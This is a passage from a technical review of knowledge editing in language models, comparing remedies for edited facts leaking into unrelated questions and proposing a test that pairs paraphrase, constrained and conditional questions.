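A system can reduce leaks by storing updates outside the model and adding one to the prompt only when a question needs it. MeLLo, which Zhang and colleagues describe, stores all edited facts this way and prompts the model repeatedly until its answer agrees with them. Retrieval then determines where an edit applies, much as GRACE's radius does. But a written update can include conditions that an edit's subject, relation and object leave out. For example, "Donald Trump has been president since 20 January 2025" at least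 gives the model the date it needs to answer a question about 2023. The drawbacks are that the text takes up space in the prompt, the search can miss it, and the model may still give its old answer.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on leaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the Inference | Target of the edit | 9 to 24 points fewer on other attributes | 3 to 5 points on paraphrases |
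| Attention regulariser, with ROME or MEMIT | Attention to the subject | 9 to 20 points fewer on other attributes | 1 to 3 points on paraphrases |
| RETS | Position of the edit | 30 to 37 points fewer on other attributes | 19 to 25 points on paraphrases, more leaks to other subjects |
| Lower learning rate | Search for the new value | Fewer than Learn the Inference in one model | More steps, unclear effect on paraphrases |
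| Facts about the same subject | Training sentences | Fewer on all four EVOKE tasks | Writing and checking the facts |
| Stepping-stone | Training text | Priming down 50% to 75% | Rewriting the text |
| Ignore-k | Weight update | Priming down 96% in PaLM 2 | Unclear effect on use of the fact |
| GRACE | External store | Close to the unedited model | Misses nearly all paraphrases |
| EngramEdit | Lookup table | Little change for neighbouring subjects | Needs a suitable model |
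| Fact in the prompt | Prompt | None without the fact, more with it | Prompt space and retrieval |

A lower learning rate is the obvious first thing to try when editing an ordinary model's weights, because it needs no extra data and almost no new code. Also training on facts about the same subject is sensible. For a fact that changes often or depends on conditions, a dated written update seems safer than a weight edit.

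### A test that includes the cost

A fair test should pair every paraphrase question with a constrained question and a conditional one. For an edit that replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president, the questions might be as follows.

| Type | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Who holds the US presidency? | Donald Trump |
| Constrained: other attribute | When did the United States declare independence? | 1776 |
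| Constrained: other subject | Who is the president of France? | Emmanuel Macron |
| Conditional: date | Who was the US president in 2023? | Joe Biden |
| Conditional: premise | Suppose Biden had won the 2024 election and served a full term. Who would be president in 2026? | Joe Biden |
| Conditional: story | In a novel, Biden is president in 2026. Who is president in the novel? | Joe Biden |

The test itself could run like this:

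1. **Write matched sets.** Each set has one paraphrase, one constrained and one conditional question, all in the same format, since recall can depend on the format.
2. **Remove unfair questions.** Drop constrained and conditional questions that the unedited model gets wrong, and any whose answer the edit could reasonably change. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 for the second kind. If an edit makes the chemist Carl Bosch Canadian, for example, his birthplace might change too, but his gender should not.
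3. **Run three versions.** Test the unedited model, the edited model, and the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. The third shows whether a weight edit does better than simply stating the fact.
4. **Let the model write.** Sort its answers into correct answers, leaks, reversions and other errors. Record the probability of the edited answer before and after the edit as well, to help separate leaks from damage.
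5. **Score whole sets.** A set counts as correct only if all three answers are right. An editor that never applies the fact scores zero, and so does one that applies it everywhere.
6. **Compare methods at equal success on paraphrases.** Adjust the radius, learning rate or penalty on separate edits until the methods do about equally well on paraphrases, then compare their leaks on new edits.

The last step matters most for comparing remedies, because almost any method can reduce leaks by teaching the model the fact less well. With about 1,070 sets, each from a different edit, the margin of error on the overall score would be at most three points either way.
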